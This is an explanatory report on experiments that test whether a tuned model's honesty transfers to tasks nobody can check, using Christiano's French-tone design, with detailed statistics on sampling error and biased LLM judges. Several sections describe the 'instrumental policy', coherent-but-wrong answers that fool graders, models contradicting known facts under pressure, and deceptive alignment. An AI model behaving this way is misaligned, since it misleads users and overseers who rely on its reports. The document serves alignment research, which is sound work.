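# Measuring and closing the gap between what a model is tuned for and how it should behave on new tasks

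## What the gap is and how it was first posed as an experiment

A large language model is a program that produces text, and developers build it in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they feed it an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It has learned a good deal about grammar, facts and tone, because these help with prediction. But pretraining rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true or useful.

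After pretraining, developers fine-tune the base model on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't require worked examples. Instead, the model writes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. RL needs more scores than people have time to give, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to score answers or to choose the better of two. The tuning objective is whatever the training signal rewards after pretraining, such as a match with a correct label, coherence, or a grader's approval.

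The tuned model will eventually be given material that differs from what it learned from. Researchers call any such difference a distribution shift. Many shifts are harmless. For example, a model tuned on questions about novels will probably handle questions about short stories. When the difference matters for behaviour, the new material is called out of distribution.

The gap arises because developers can only reward what they or their programs can check, and they can only check some tasks, called the source tasks. They then use the model on other tasks, the target tasks, where they want behaviour that the tuning did not directly reward. Usually, they want the model to answer truthfully, even when nobody can check the answer. A model can score perfectly on the tuning objective and still fall short of this intended behaviour.

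### Missing ability and unused ability

Suppose a tuned model misjudges the mood of a French letter. It may lack the ability to detect the mood because it does not read French well enough. Or it may have the ability but not use it as intended. In that case, the mood already affects its predictions, so it predicts another angry paragraph after an angry one, but it does not use that information when asked about the mood.

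Alignment researchers discuss this pair as *2-D Robustness*, after a forum post that treats robustness of capability and robustness of alignment as separate dimensions. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. More pretraining may well supply a missing ability, but it won't necessarily get an existing one used, since a stronger model can have more knowledge and still leave it out of its answers.

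Unused ability is easy to find in current models. In 2026 Anthropic published a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, some of them built to catch models contradicting themselves. For these, the researchers first asked a model for a fact in a neutral setting, then applied pressure and checked whether the answer changed. Models did contradict facts they had stated correctly earlier. The method separates honesty (saying what one believes) from accuracy (believing what is true), and it doesn't require deciding whether the model meant to deceive. However, it tests pressure rather than transfer to a new kind of task, so it establishes only that a model can know a fact and report something else.

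### From Klingon to French

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RL from human feedback, first posed the transfer problem as a puzzle about an alien language. *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020) imagines a model trained on plenty of English and Klingon, with no parallel texts and no bilingual speakers to help. The model becomes fluent in both. In some sense it knows what Klingon phrases mean, and it ought to be able to explain them in English, even when they have no neat equivalent. For example, it could say that a word seems to denote a small animal rather like a frog. The puzzle is to find a tuning objective that rewards the model for explaining Klingon as well as it can.

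Human feedback fails because it requires a person to say which of two English explanations is better, and no English speaker can. Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, does little better. If one model claims that "qapla" means great success and the other that it means minor success, the evidence is spread across many sentences, each weak on its own and intelligible only to someone who already knows the other words in it. The model may not be able to cite that evidence, just as a fluent speaker of Spanish cannot list the documents that taught them a word. Hiring better-informed graders would not solve the problem for long either. Christiano expected future models to produce knowledge that no human has. A user who is told that a business plan will make a lot of money must then either trust the model's intuition or do without it.

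Klingon makes a clean thought experiment and a poor laboratory, since nobody can mark the final answers. Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) replaces it with French. The model, something like OpenAI's GPT-3, has learned to predict sentences in both English and French, but without a large set of translations. The experimenter wants it to answer questions in English about French sentences, and sorts those questions into a few categories:

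- grammar, such as why a certain form would be an error;
- definitions, such as what a given word means in its sentence;
- tone, such as whether the speaker seems angry or sad.

The experimenter then pretends that the human overseers, working from a textbook and a dictionary, can grade answers about grammar and definitions but not tone. Bilingual speakers supply or grade answers in the first two categories only, and the experimenter tunes the model on those. Afterwards, the same speakers grade the model's answers about tone. This last step would be impossible if the model's knowledge were really superhuman, so the experiment has to use a subject that some people understand.

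Christiano laid the design out as a grid, an idea he credited to a talk by the machine learning researcher John Schulman. With one further row, which comes from a later step in the proposal, it looks like this:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses to predict | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick means that training has selected the model for using that kind of knowledge in that way. Pretraining fills the top row, because a model that ignored tone would predict French text less well. Tuning on marked answers fills the first two cells of the bottom row. Nothing in training fills the last cell, because the overseers have no true answers about tone to reward. The question is whether the training that fills the other cells will also lead the model to do what the last cell describes.

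The top row sets this experiment apart from ordinary research on generalisation, which tests whether a model copes with new material at all. Here the experimenter chooses a domain the model can already predict and tests whether its means of reporting what it has learned carries over too. In practice the tick under "Tone" is a matter of degree. A model may have only a partial grasp of tone, or may not have learned exactly what people mean by the word, and in either case some wrong answers will reflect missing ability.

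Questions about tone may be harder than questions about grammar, so a lower score on tone need not mean that transfer failed. Christiano recommended fixing one category for evaluation and comparing a model trained on that category with one that was not.

### Training for plausibility

Christiano guessed that the plain version, with two categories of correct answers and no other help, would not work. A model given marked answers only about grammar and definitions has little indication of what an answer about tone should look like. If asked whether the author is angry or sad, it might give a definition instead of answering, such as "en colère" means "angry".

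A person who knows no French can see that this reply is wrong. They can also see that "the use of this word suggests the author is more likely to be sad than angry" is the right kind of answer, though they can't tell whether it is correct. Christiano therefore proposed rewarding answers about grammar and definitions for being correct and, in parallel, answers about tone for being plausible (the middle row of the grid). This removes the models that give implausible answers about tone and leaves two kinds: those that tell the truth and those that, in Christiano's words, "have learned how to bullshit effectively". Since the training also forces the model to be truthful in two of the three categories, telling the truth in all three might be the easiest thing for it to learn.

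Overseers can make the checks stricter by comparing the claimed tone with the sentence's literal meaning and penalising a poor fit, or by asking about the same construction in several contexts and seeing whether the descriptions agree. They can also drop the correct answers and train on such checks alone. This is pure coherence tuning, whereas in correctness tuning the reward depends on whether the answer is right.

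### Why so few categories

Christiano wanted the grid to have only three to five columns, even though machine learning systems usually generalise best from many varied examples, because he had its eventual use in mind. In that use, the columns would hold questions that people can answer quickly, questions they can answer with careful thought, questions where careful people make mistakes that a really thorough analysis catches, and questions that people never get right. The overseers can answer the first three kinds and need answers to the fourth. A model would have to make one jump to a new regime after only a couple of earlier jumps, and an experiment with a thousand interchangeable categories would be little guide to whether it could. Christiano did think it worth measuring the effect of variety within a column.

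He doubted that grammar, definitions and tone were the best division, and suggested others. The columns could be language pairs, with tuning on German and Spanish and a test on French. They could be levels of difficulty, with tuning on sentences at first-grade to eighth-grade reading level and a test at college level, or kinds of text, with tuning on fiction and news and a test on informal dialogue. The experiment could also use a task other than translation. For example, a model that plays Go and answers questions in English could learn to say whether a group of stones is alive or dead, and then be tested on whether it truthfully reports what it expects its opponent to do. If transfer worked for some of these splits and failed for others, it would be useful to know why.

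### The instrumental policy

The experiment grew out of a fear that Christiano described in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He considered an AI that learns to do a job and also to answer questions about the world, with training answers only for questions that humans can reliably settle. Two different policies would do well on that training set. Under the intended policy, the model translates its internal knowledge into plain language. Under the instrumental policy, it produces whatever will score well, for instance by predicting what a human would say. The two policies agree on every question that humans can answer, but they diverge on the questions that matter, which are the ones humans can't answer.

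Christiano had defined the instrumental policy a year earlier, in a passage that *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* quotes. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, for giving output y to input x. Suppose L is low for answers that are correct where people can check them, and plausible and consistent where they cannot. The instrumental policy outputs the y that minimizes L(x, y) for each x. The combined training in the French experiment uses almost exactly this loss, so adding plausibility checks does not by itself exclude the instrumental policy, which would pass every check the graders can run.

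Training might find the wrong policy for at least two reasons. First, human answers contain predictable mistakes, and a model that reproduces them gets a lower loss than one that answers honestly. Second, a model that already needs to predict people for other purposes can reuse that ability to predict graders, whereas honest reporting may require a new ability to put its internal representations into words. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, uses a later form of the same contrast, between a "direct translator" and a "human simulator".

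Christiano expected GPT-3 to fail in cruder ways than by adopting the instrumental policy, and he thought the experiment was worth running for that reason. The instrumental policy would stand out as the main reason for pessimism if existing models transferred well, while bad transfer would give researchers more ordinary problems to study immediately. Telling people what they want to hear takes no long-term planning, so he also expected simple versions of the policy to appear well before deceptive alignment, in which a model complies with training to pursue some aim of its own.

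### Can coherence checks force the truth?

In reply to the proposal, the researcher Jonathan Uesato gave a rough estimate of more than 80% for the chance of a negative result. Uesato thought the model would probably get a fair share of the target questions right, and that many people would be impressed. But it would give coherent but wrong answers more often than a model trained directly on tone, and Uesato thought it irresponsible to rely on a model for important decisions if a substantial fraction of its answers looked right but were wrong. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%. The two estimates disagree less than they seem to, because so much depends on what counts as success. Another commenter asked what anyone should conclude if, hypothetically, 10% of answers were coherent but wrong after tuning for correctness and 17% were after tuning for coherence.

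The sharper disagreement was over plausibility training. Uesato argued that optimising for "plausible but not necessarily correct" answers will produce answers of that kind. On this view, if honesty does not transfer without the checks, adding them will make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, and the remaining errors will be harder to spot. The extra row in the grid may therefore hide the problem.

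Christiano replied by picturing all possible ways of answering questions as a vast space in which honesty is a single point. Finding that point unaided would be hopeless, but each plausibility check removes a large region. After enough checks, only a few isolated points may remain, and the question is then whether honesty is the easiest of these to learn. He conceded that the literal picture was too optimistic. His underlying claim was that looking coherent under any investigation a human might try takes a lot of work, and that a model able to do that work must already understand what people mean by their questions. The checks also teach the model, because making it explain in English what contributes to tone helps to settle what the word "tone" refers to.

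Uesato did not accept that only isolated points would remain. Uesato argued that a completely honest policy would pass the checks, but so would a coherent policy that was often inaccurate, and so would policies with every degree of inaccuracy in between. Uesato cited the many cases in which models had learned to exploit a badly specified reward, as well as summarisation systems trained with less careful raters, and put the chance that plausibility training alone would work below 1%. Christiano answered that nobody had really run the experiment, because careless raters are careless about coherence too, and no one in those cases had asked several questions about one text and compared the replies. Uesato granted this but still counted the failures of half-hearted attempts as evidence. That seems right, because those failures show that weak checks leave plenty of room for error, though they don't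 show how much strong checks would leave.

The argument is almost exact where Christiano compares coherence checks with amplification, a method that answers a hard question by first answering easier ones. Let a be the answers to the easier questions and b the answer to the hard one, and suppose a known rule f turns a into b. If a is true, passing a check that requires b = f(a) guarantees that b is true. For example, if a model has correctly marked which words in a letter are names of months, the check fails if the model then gives the wrong number of months mentioned.

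Uesato accepted the logic but objected that the condition rarely holds. Sub-answers usually narrow the answer without determining it, and there are endless further sub-questions that nobody asked. For example, someone who knows the literal meaning of every word in a sentence can still miss the writer's irony, so "sincere" and "bitter" may both be consistent with the sub-answers. Christiano noted a second weakness. Amplification adjusts only the answer to fit the sub-answers, whereas training for consistency can also change a true sub-answer to fit a false answer. Consistency with true sub-answers therefore leads to a true answer only when the sub-answers tightly constrain it and are kept fixed during training. How often this happens varies by task.

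The two did agree that a negative result would count against the hope that honesty simply transfers to questions nobody can check, but not against scalable oversight. Scalable oversight, the other main hope, uses AI assistance so that people can check more. Jan Leike made the same distinction in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Uesato was more confident in oversight, while Christiano suspected that it would eventually have to rely partly on generalisation.

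### What the model may have read already

A positive result would be harder to interpret. Christiano's biggest concern about the experiment was that a model might answer honestly because it had seen many similar answers in pretraining. Textbooks and language forums, for instance, contain material very close to honest answers to questions about French sentences, while convincing nonsense about such sentences is much rarer. This help from pretraining would vanish on questions that no human can answer, since nobody has written those answers down. The concern has, if anything, grown since 2021, as developers have trained on larger collections of text.

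The best remedy is a domain without such a record. Christiano suggested a system that plays the video game StarCraft and explains what is happening, with no text about StarCraft in its pretraining data. He was still content to begin with French, because good transfer there would be surprising enough to be worthwhile, and researchers could move to harder domains once they had seen it. He was less worried that the division between categories such as grammar and tone differs from the division between what humans can and cannot answer. Researchers concerned about this difference could start with harder reading levels, or with technical language that most bilingual speakers do not know.

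The experiment uses domains where the model's capabilities already generalise, so greater capability would not obviously fix a failure there. Christiano was sceptical of anyone who accepted that current models fail to transfer from a few categories but expected future models to succeed merely because they were smarter.

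## Setting up the comparison and counting the errors

The experiment compares several versions of one base model on one target task. As far as possible, the versions should differ only in what the developers rewarded during tuning. Christiano's French example can illustrate the whole procedure, with grammar and definitions as the source tasks and tone as the target.

### Choosing the behaviour and the split

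The experimenter starts by writing down the intended behaviour in enough detail that two graders would usually agree on whether an answer shows it. For example, "the model names the attitude a fluent reader would take the writer to have, and says when the sentence leaves that attitude unclear" is more useful than "the model is honest about tone", which is too vague. The experimenter also needs to decide borderline cases at this stage, such as whether "angry" counts as right when a fluent reader would say "irritated", or whether the model should report the cheerful words of an ironic sentence or the bitterness behind them. Deciding these cases after reading the answers can easily favour one model unintentionally.

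The next step is to divide the tasks into source and target, using one of the splits from *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Each split brings its own rival explanation for a low target score:

| Split | Source tasks | Target task | Why the score might be low even if honesty transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of knowledge | Grammar, definitions | Tone | The model misunderstands what sort of answer people want |
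| Difficulty | School-level sentences | College-level sentences | The sentences are too hard for the model |
| Domain | Fiction, news | Informal dialogue | The model has seen too little slang |
| Language | German, Spanish | French | The model knows less French |

The best split is the one that most resembles how the model will be used. If the concern is questions too hard for people to check, a split by difficulty will be more informative than a split by language.

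Holding out the target means keeping correct target answers away from every version meant to work without them. Leaks are easy to miss. A definition in the source data may mention that a word sounds bitter, or the experimenter may stop training when accuracy on tone peaks, which uses the held-out answers to pick the model. Making such choices on source questions is safer, as is dividing the target questions into training and test sets before any tuning begins. All the questions about one French sentence should go into the same set.

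### The versions to compare

Four versions are enough for most purposes:

| Version | Signal on source questions | Signal on target questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted base model | None | None |
| Source-tuned | Correct answers | None |
| Source plus coherence-tuned | Correct answers | Coherence checks |
| Correctness-tuned | Correct answers | Correct answers |

Each row adds or changes one thing. Comparing the base model with the source-tuned model shows how much tuning on grammar and definitions helps with tone. The next row shows what coherence checks add, and the last shows how much better the model does when someone who knows the correct answers marks its answers about tone.

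A fifth version, with coherence checks and no correct answers, is often worth the extra work. In the discussion of the proposal, Christiano thought it more likely than not that, if combining source answers with coherence checks worked, one of the two would also work alone. The source-tuned version tests whether source answers are enough by themselves, and the fifth version tests the same for coherence checks.

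All the versions answer the same target questions, as Christiano recommended, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the source-tuned model scores 90% on grammar and 75% on tone. If the correctness-tuned model scores only 76% on tone, then tone is a harder task and poor transfer explains almost none of the drop. If it scores 89%, poor transfer probably explains most of the drop. An experimenter with more resources can repeat the comparison with grammar held out and then with definitions held out, still comparing models only within a task.

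Data and compute have to match for a similar reason. If the correctness-tuned model gets 5,000 extra examples and the source-tuned model gets none, the correctness-tuned model has also had more training in answering questions. To even this out, the experimenter can give the source-tuned model 5,000 extra source examples. The coherence-tuned and correctness-tuned models should train on the same target questions, from the same starting checkpoint, with the same algorithm and number of updates. For example, both could use RL, with one rewarded for coherent answers and the other for correct ones. No match is perfect, since a correct label carries more information than a mark for coherence, but that difference is part of what the experiment is about.

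Small mismatches matter because the effect of the objective may also be small. One participant in the 2021 discussion guessed that, for plain translation, making the model ten times larger would help more than improving the objective. But for explanations of French sentences, Christiano expected a model tuned on coherence and related tasks to beat an untuned model ten times its size.

### Three kinds of answer

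Graders need to judge separately whether each answer is coherent and whether it is correct. Someone who knows no French can judge coherence using a fixed list of checks. A bilingual speaker, or someone using an answer key written by bilingual speakers, then judges correctness. Neither grader should know which version produced the answer.

The error count sorts answers into correct, incoherent, and coherent but wrong. If a question is about the tone of a furious sentence, "the writer is angry" is correct, a dictionary definition of "colère" is incoherent, and "the writer is disappointed but calm" is coherent but wrong. Answers such as "I can't tell" should have their own category, because otherwise a model can reduce its errors by declining to answer. An answer that is true but contradicts the model's other answers also needs a rule, and it makes sense to count it as incoherent if users would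 throw it away.

The commenter's hypothetical result from 2021 shows why the categories matter. Both models give incoherent answers 10% of the time. The correctness-tuned model is coherent but wrong on another 10% of questions, and the coherence-tuned model on another 17%. The other figures follow:

| | Correctness-tuned | Coherence-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | 10% | 10% |
| Coherent but wrong | 10% | 17% |
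| Correct | 80% | 73% |
| All errors | 20% | 27% |
| Errors among coherent answers | 10/90 = 11.1% | 17/90 = 18.9% |

For a user who can recognise and discard incoherent answers, the last row matters more than the total error rate. Nearly one in nine of the answers this user keeps is wrong with correctness tuning, and nearly one in five with coherence tuning. Switching from correctness to coherence tuning raises the total error rate by about a third (from 20% to 27%), but it raises the errors that the user can't spot by 70%.

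The two measures agree here because both models are incoherent equally often, but they can disagree. For example, a source-tuned model might be incoherent on 25% of questions and coherent but wrong on 10%. If adding coherence checks changes these figures to 5% and 20%, total errors fall from 35% to 25%, but the error rate among coherent answers rises from 13.3% to 21.1%. Reporting only total accuracy would hide this increase, which illustrates Uesato's worry about plausibility training.

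### Is a seven-point gap a negative result?

Christiano said he would tentatively read the hypothetical 10% and 17% result as negative. The commenter who had made it up doubted that it would support any firm conclusion, partly because correct labels might also teach a model more about tone. Christiano agreed that convincing results would take careful work, but he thought even a first pair of numbers would be enough to tell roughly what was going on and what to measure next.

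Whether the result is negative depends on the standard. Christiano wanted to know whether transfer could support an alignment method that keeps working however capable models become, so his standard was answers that reflect everything the model knows. A seven-point shortfall does not meet it. A company choosing between two products might well accept the same shortfall if correct labels were expensive, and Christiano remarked that even an improvement worth a 10% increase in model size could matter economically.

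He was more interested in how the gap would change. As the coherence checks become stricter, accuracy might approach that of the correctness-tuned model or level off well below it. The gap might also close as base models improve, or stay the same. A seven-point gap is encouraging if the gap was twenty points in a smaller model, but the same gap at every size suggests that the tuning objective leaves out something that capability does not supply. The experimenter should therefore plan to test several levels of strictness and several model sizes, and say in advance how large a gap would count as failure.

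### Sampling error

The percentages so far are true rates, but an experiment only estimates them from a finite number of questions. Suppose each model answers its own random sample of n questions. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of coherent but wrong answers, the standard error of the difference (its typical error from sampling) is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With error rates of 0.10 and 0.17 and 100 questions per model, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −2 to 16 points. This range includes both no gap and a gap more than twice the true 7 points. With 1,000 questions per model, the interval shrinks to between 4 and 10 points. An 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero requires about 370 questions per model.

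To claim that the gap has closed, the experimenter should fix a margin beforehand, say two points, and check that the whole interval lies within it. An interval that merely includes zero is not enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

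Pairing, or giving both models the same questions, usually narrows the confidence interval without requiring more questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and pairing stops a run of them from counting against only one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the difference between the models' scores on each question, then the standard error of those differences. The variance falls more when the same questions tend to be hard for both models.

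Suppose both models answer the same 100 questions. Both give coherent but wrong answers to eight of them, only the coherence-tuned model does so on another nine, and only the correctness-tuned model does so on another two. The variance of the difference on a single question is 0.09 + 0.02 − 0.07² = 0.105, compared with 0.231 for separate samples. The interval now runs from about 0.6 to 13.4 points. With 1,000 questions and the same overlap, it runs from 5 to 9 points.

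The improvement is real, but 100 questions are still too few. The formula relies on an approximation that works poorly when the models differ on only eleven questions. An exact sign test gives a p-value of 6.5%, just above the usual 5% threshold. This is the probability that eleven fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as nine to two.

A model that samples its answers may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates it from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half need to differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison. Pairing the results by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2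 and 4. In one comparison of two training runs from the same checkpoint, the noise from questions was only about a sixth of the noise from sampled answers. The versions in the French experiment also share a starting point, so averaging may help as much there.

The first few extra answers help most. In Miller's simple case, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Making the model's output less random is a poor substitute, because it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

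**Related questions.** Ten answers to one question provide less information than answers to ten independent questions, and so do answers to ten questions about one passage. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with about sixteen questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. In the French experiment, an analyst who estimates the interval by resampling should therefore resample whole sentences, each with all its questions. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting them would make intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. A reported range of 4 to 10 points would become 2 to 12 in the milder case and would extend just below zero in the worse one.

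**Training runs.** None of these intervals covers random variation between training runs. Two models tuned the same way will differ somewhat if they see the examples in a different order. If the experimenter tunes each version only once, the interval describes those particular models and can't show that one tuning method beats another. Three to five runs of each version give at least a rough idea of the spread. A seven-point gap between methods means little if repeated runs of one method differ by six points.

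### When the grader is fooled

Bilingual graders are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as a judge. The judge is likely to pass answers that are coherent but wrong. Suppose it passes 30% of them and makes no other mistakes. It will record 7% instead of 10% for the correctness-tuned model and 11.9% instead of 17% for the coherence-tuned model, which shrinks the gap from 7 points to 4.9. Adding questions doesn't correct this error. With 2,000 questions per model, the interval would run from about 3.1 to 6.7 points and exclude the true gap of 7.

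If the judge also rejects 10% of correct answers, the measured gap shrinks further, to 4.2 points. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

This formula assumes that the judge treats both models alike, which is doubtful here. Coherence tuning rewards answers for looking right, so the tuned model's mistakes may be unusually convincing. If the judge passes 30% of the correctness-tuned model's coherent errors but 60% of the coherence-tuned model's, it records rates of 7% and 6.8%, and the worse model appears very slightly better. The risk is greatest when the same judge supplies the coherence checks in training and grades the final test, because training will have favoured the errors that judge misses.

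#### How often judges pass wrong answers

A figure of 30% is realistic, though the rate varies greatly with the task and the information the judge is given. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge this lenient would reduce the seven-point gap to less than two points.

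Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two judges on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judges saw a smaller model's reasoning without its final choice, and had to say whether the reasoning led to the right answer. They had no answer key. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge passed:

| Subject | Mistral Large judging Gemma 3 | Mistral Large judging Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 4 judging Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 judging Qwen 2.5 |
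|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 36% | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Mathematics | 49% | 43% | 24% | 25% |
| Biology | 65% | 61% | 57% | 45% |
| Law | 72% | 66% | 38% | 36% |

The low rates in engineering are less impressive than they look because Gemma 4 also rejected about half of the right answers there. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind with one judge and 12.7 with the other. Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's right answers but at most 3% of Qwen 2.5's.

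Judges grade better when they have a reference to check answers against. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 short science answers and a checklist of ten claims for each. In some answers, a sentence on the right topic made a different claim from the one on the list. The judge credited 10.4% of the claims that were absent and missed 0.1% of those that were present. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with the official answers to legal questions passed about 3% of wrong answers but rejected 15% of right ones, often because they were underspecified.

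An answer key helps only if it is correct. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models mark physics answers. Giving the models a false solution raised their average marking error from about 0.04–0.12 to 0.29–0.60.

Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that these shared errors kept majority voting from reliably improving grading. In the study of programming feedback, a majority vote of all 14 models caught only 19.2% of invalid comments. Jain and colleagues raised this to only 30.9% by rejecting any comment that at least four judges had marked invalid.

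#### Correcting the judge

A sample of answers that people have graded allows a correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

true accuracy = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For instance, 73 of the coherence-tuned model's 90 coherent answers are correct, or 81.1%. The judge that passes 30% of wrong answers accepts 86.8% of these coherent answers, and computing (0.868 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.7 recovers the true rate of 0.811.

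The correction requires human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, it can take about 200 labelled examples to get an interval less than ten points wide, however many answers the judge grades. If two independent estimates each have a margin of five points, their difference has a margin of about seven, which is as large as the gap in question. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, none of the seven judges Lee and colleagues assessed did better than using the human labels directly.

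The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the answers it grades as for the labelled sample. In Fiedler's biology test, applying error rates measured on Qwen 2.5 to both models pushed the estimate further in the wrong direction, to deficits of 22 and 33 points for Gemma 3. A method that used labelled answers from both models got the sign right but still overstated Gemma 3's lead. An experimenter who relies on a judge should therefore label a sample from every version and report the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each. For a test of a few hundred questions, having bilingual speakers grade everything is probably simpler.

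### Sorting the questions one by one

Two sets of results with the same totals can have very different causes, so the experimenter should keep a table with one row per question and a column for each model's answer. Three models are enough to start with: the prompted base model, the coherence-tuned model and the correctness-tuned model. Marking each answer right or wrong gives eight possible patterns:

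| Base | Coherence-tuned | Correctness-tuned | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The question is easy for this model |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Either kind of tuning brings out the answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Correct target labels supplied something that coherence checks did not |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the ability, or the key is wrong |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Coherence tuning spoiled a good answer |
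| Right | Right | Wrong | Correctness tuning spoiled a good answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Coherence checks helped where labels did not, or luck |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Both kinds of tuning did harm, or the key is wrong |

The table should also record whether each wrong answer was coherent. Christiano was most curious about questions that only the correctness-tuned model gets right, where coherence tuning has turned the base model's incoherent answer into a coherent but wrong one. He wanted to know whether these errors would look like clear cases of the wrong generalisation or reasonable misunderstandings of the question.

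If the coherence-tuned model has generalised wrongly, its errors should follow a pattern. Suppose it reads "Bravo, encore une réussite" ("Well done, another success") as praise when the context makes it sarcastic. If it makes the same mistake with most sarcastic sentences but does well on sincere ones, it has probably learned to report the mood of the literal words, a policy that an overseer with a dictionary would have approved throughout training. Other errors may come from misunderstanding the question. For example, the model might describe the feelings of a person quoted in the sentence when the question was about the writer. Rewording the question should fix many of these errors but few of the errors on sarcastic sentences.

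Some cases will be accidents of sampling, so the experimenter can ask each model the same question ten or fifteen times to see whether the pattern repeats. If the coherence-tuned model answers correctly on six attempts out of ten, the case is little evidence of what tuning taught it. A case where the model gives the same wrong answer every time deserves much more attention.

Stable errors of this kind are common. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when fifteen further samples all repeat it. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors did not. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning made errors more consistent. Asking a question repeatedly therefore helps to separate chance results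 from stable errors, but a coherence check that only compares repeated answers will pass many false ones.

Comparing models reveals more. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer every time, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Versions tuned from one base model probably share more of their consistent errors than two unrelated models do. The questions on which these versions consistently disagree are therefore especially useful, because the difference in tuning is the most likely cause.

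The questions where only the coherence-tuned model succeeds help show how much of the difference between the models could be chance. If there are 20 of these and 90 where only the correctness-tuned model succeeds, most of the 90 probably reflect a real difference. If there are 80 instead of 20, chance could account for most of both groups, and an experimenter who reads only the 90 will end up explaining noise.

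## Floors, ceilings and the question of what the model knows

If a model gets 27% of tone questions wrong, the error rate alone doesn't show whether it lacks the ability to judge tone or has the ability and doesn't use it. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs a floor, which is how well the model does without the tuning, and a ceiling, which is how well it would do if the tuning brought out everything it knows. The floor is fairly easy to measure, but the ceiling is much harder because nobody can directly observe what a model knows.

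### Three normalised scores

Let S be the source-tuned model's accuracy on the target task. The floor, Z, is the accuracy without that tuning, usually that of the prompted base model. The ceiling, T, is the accuracy of the same base model after tuning with correct target labels. The table gives three scores for S = 73% and T = 80%, first with a floor of 55% and then with a floor of 70%:

| Score | Formula | Question it answers | Z = 55% | Z = 70% |
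|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation score | S/T | How close does the model come to what it can apparently do? | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Differential elicitation | (S − Z)/T | How much did the tuning add, relative to what the model can do? | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Performance gap recovered | (S − Z)/(T − Z) | How much of the possible improvement did the tuning achieve? | 0.72 | 0.30 |

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two elicitation scores for a benchmark of distribution shifts. The "performance gap recovered" score comes from weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that the floor there is the small model's accuracy, so a score of 0.72 in that literature doesn't mean quite the same as 0.72 here.

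On a single target task, all three scores rank tuning methods in the same order, because each rises with S while Z and T stay fixed. The choice of score matters when comparing base models or averaging over tasks. The elicitation score suits someone deciding whether to use a model, but it includes whatever the model could do before tuning, and even lucky guesses. With a ceiling of 80%, random guessing on two-choice questions scores 0.63. Differential elicitation excludes this prior performance. Its maximum is (T − Z)/T, which is 0.31 with the lower floor and 0.13 with the higher one, so a low value may only mean that there was little room for improvement. Performance gap recovered corrects for this by dividing by that room.

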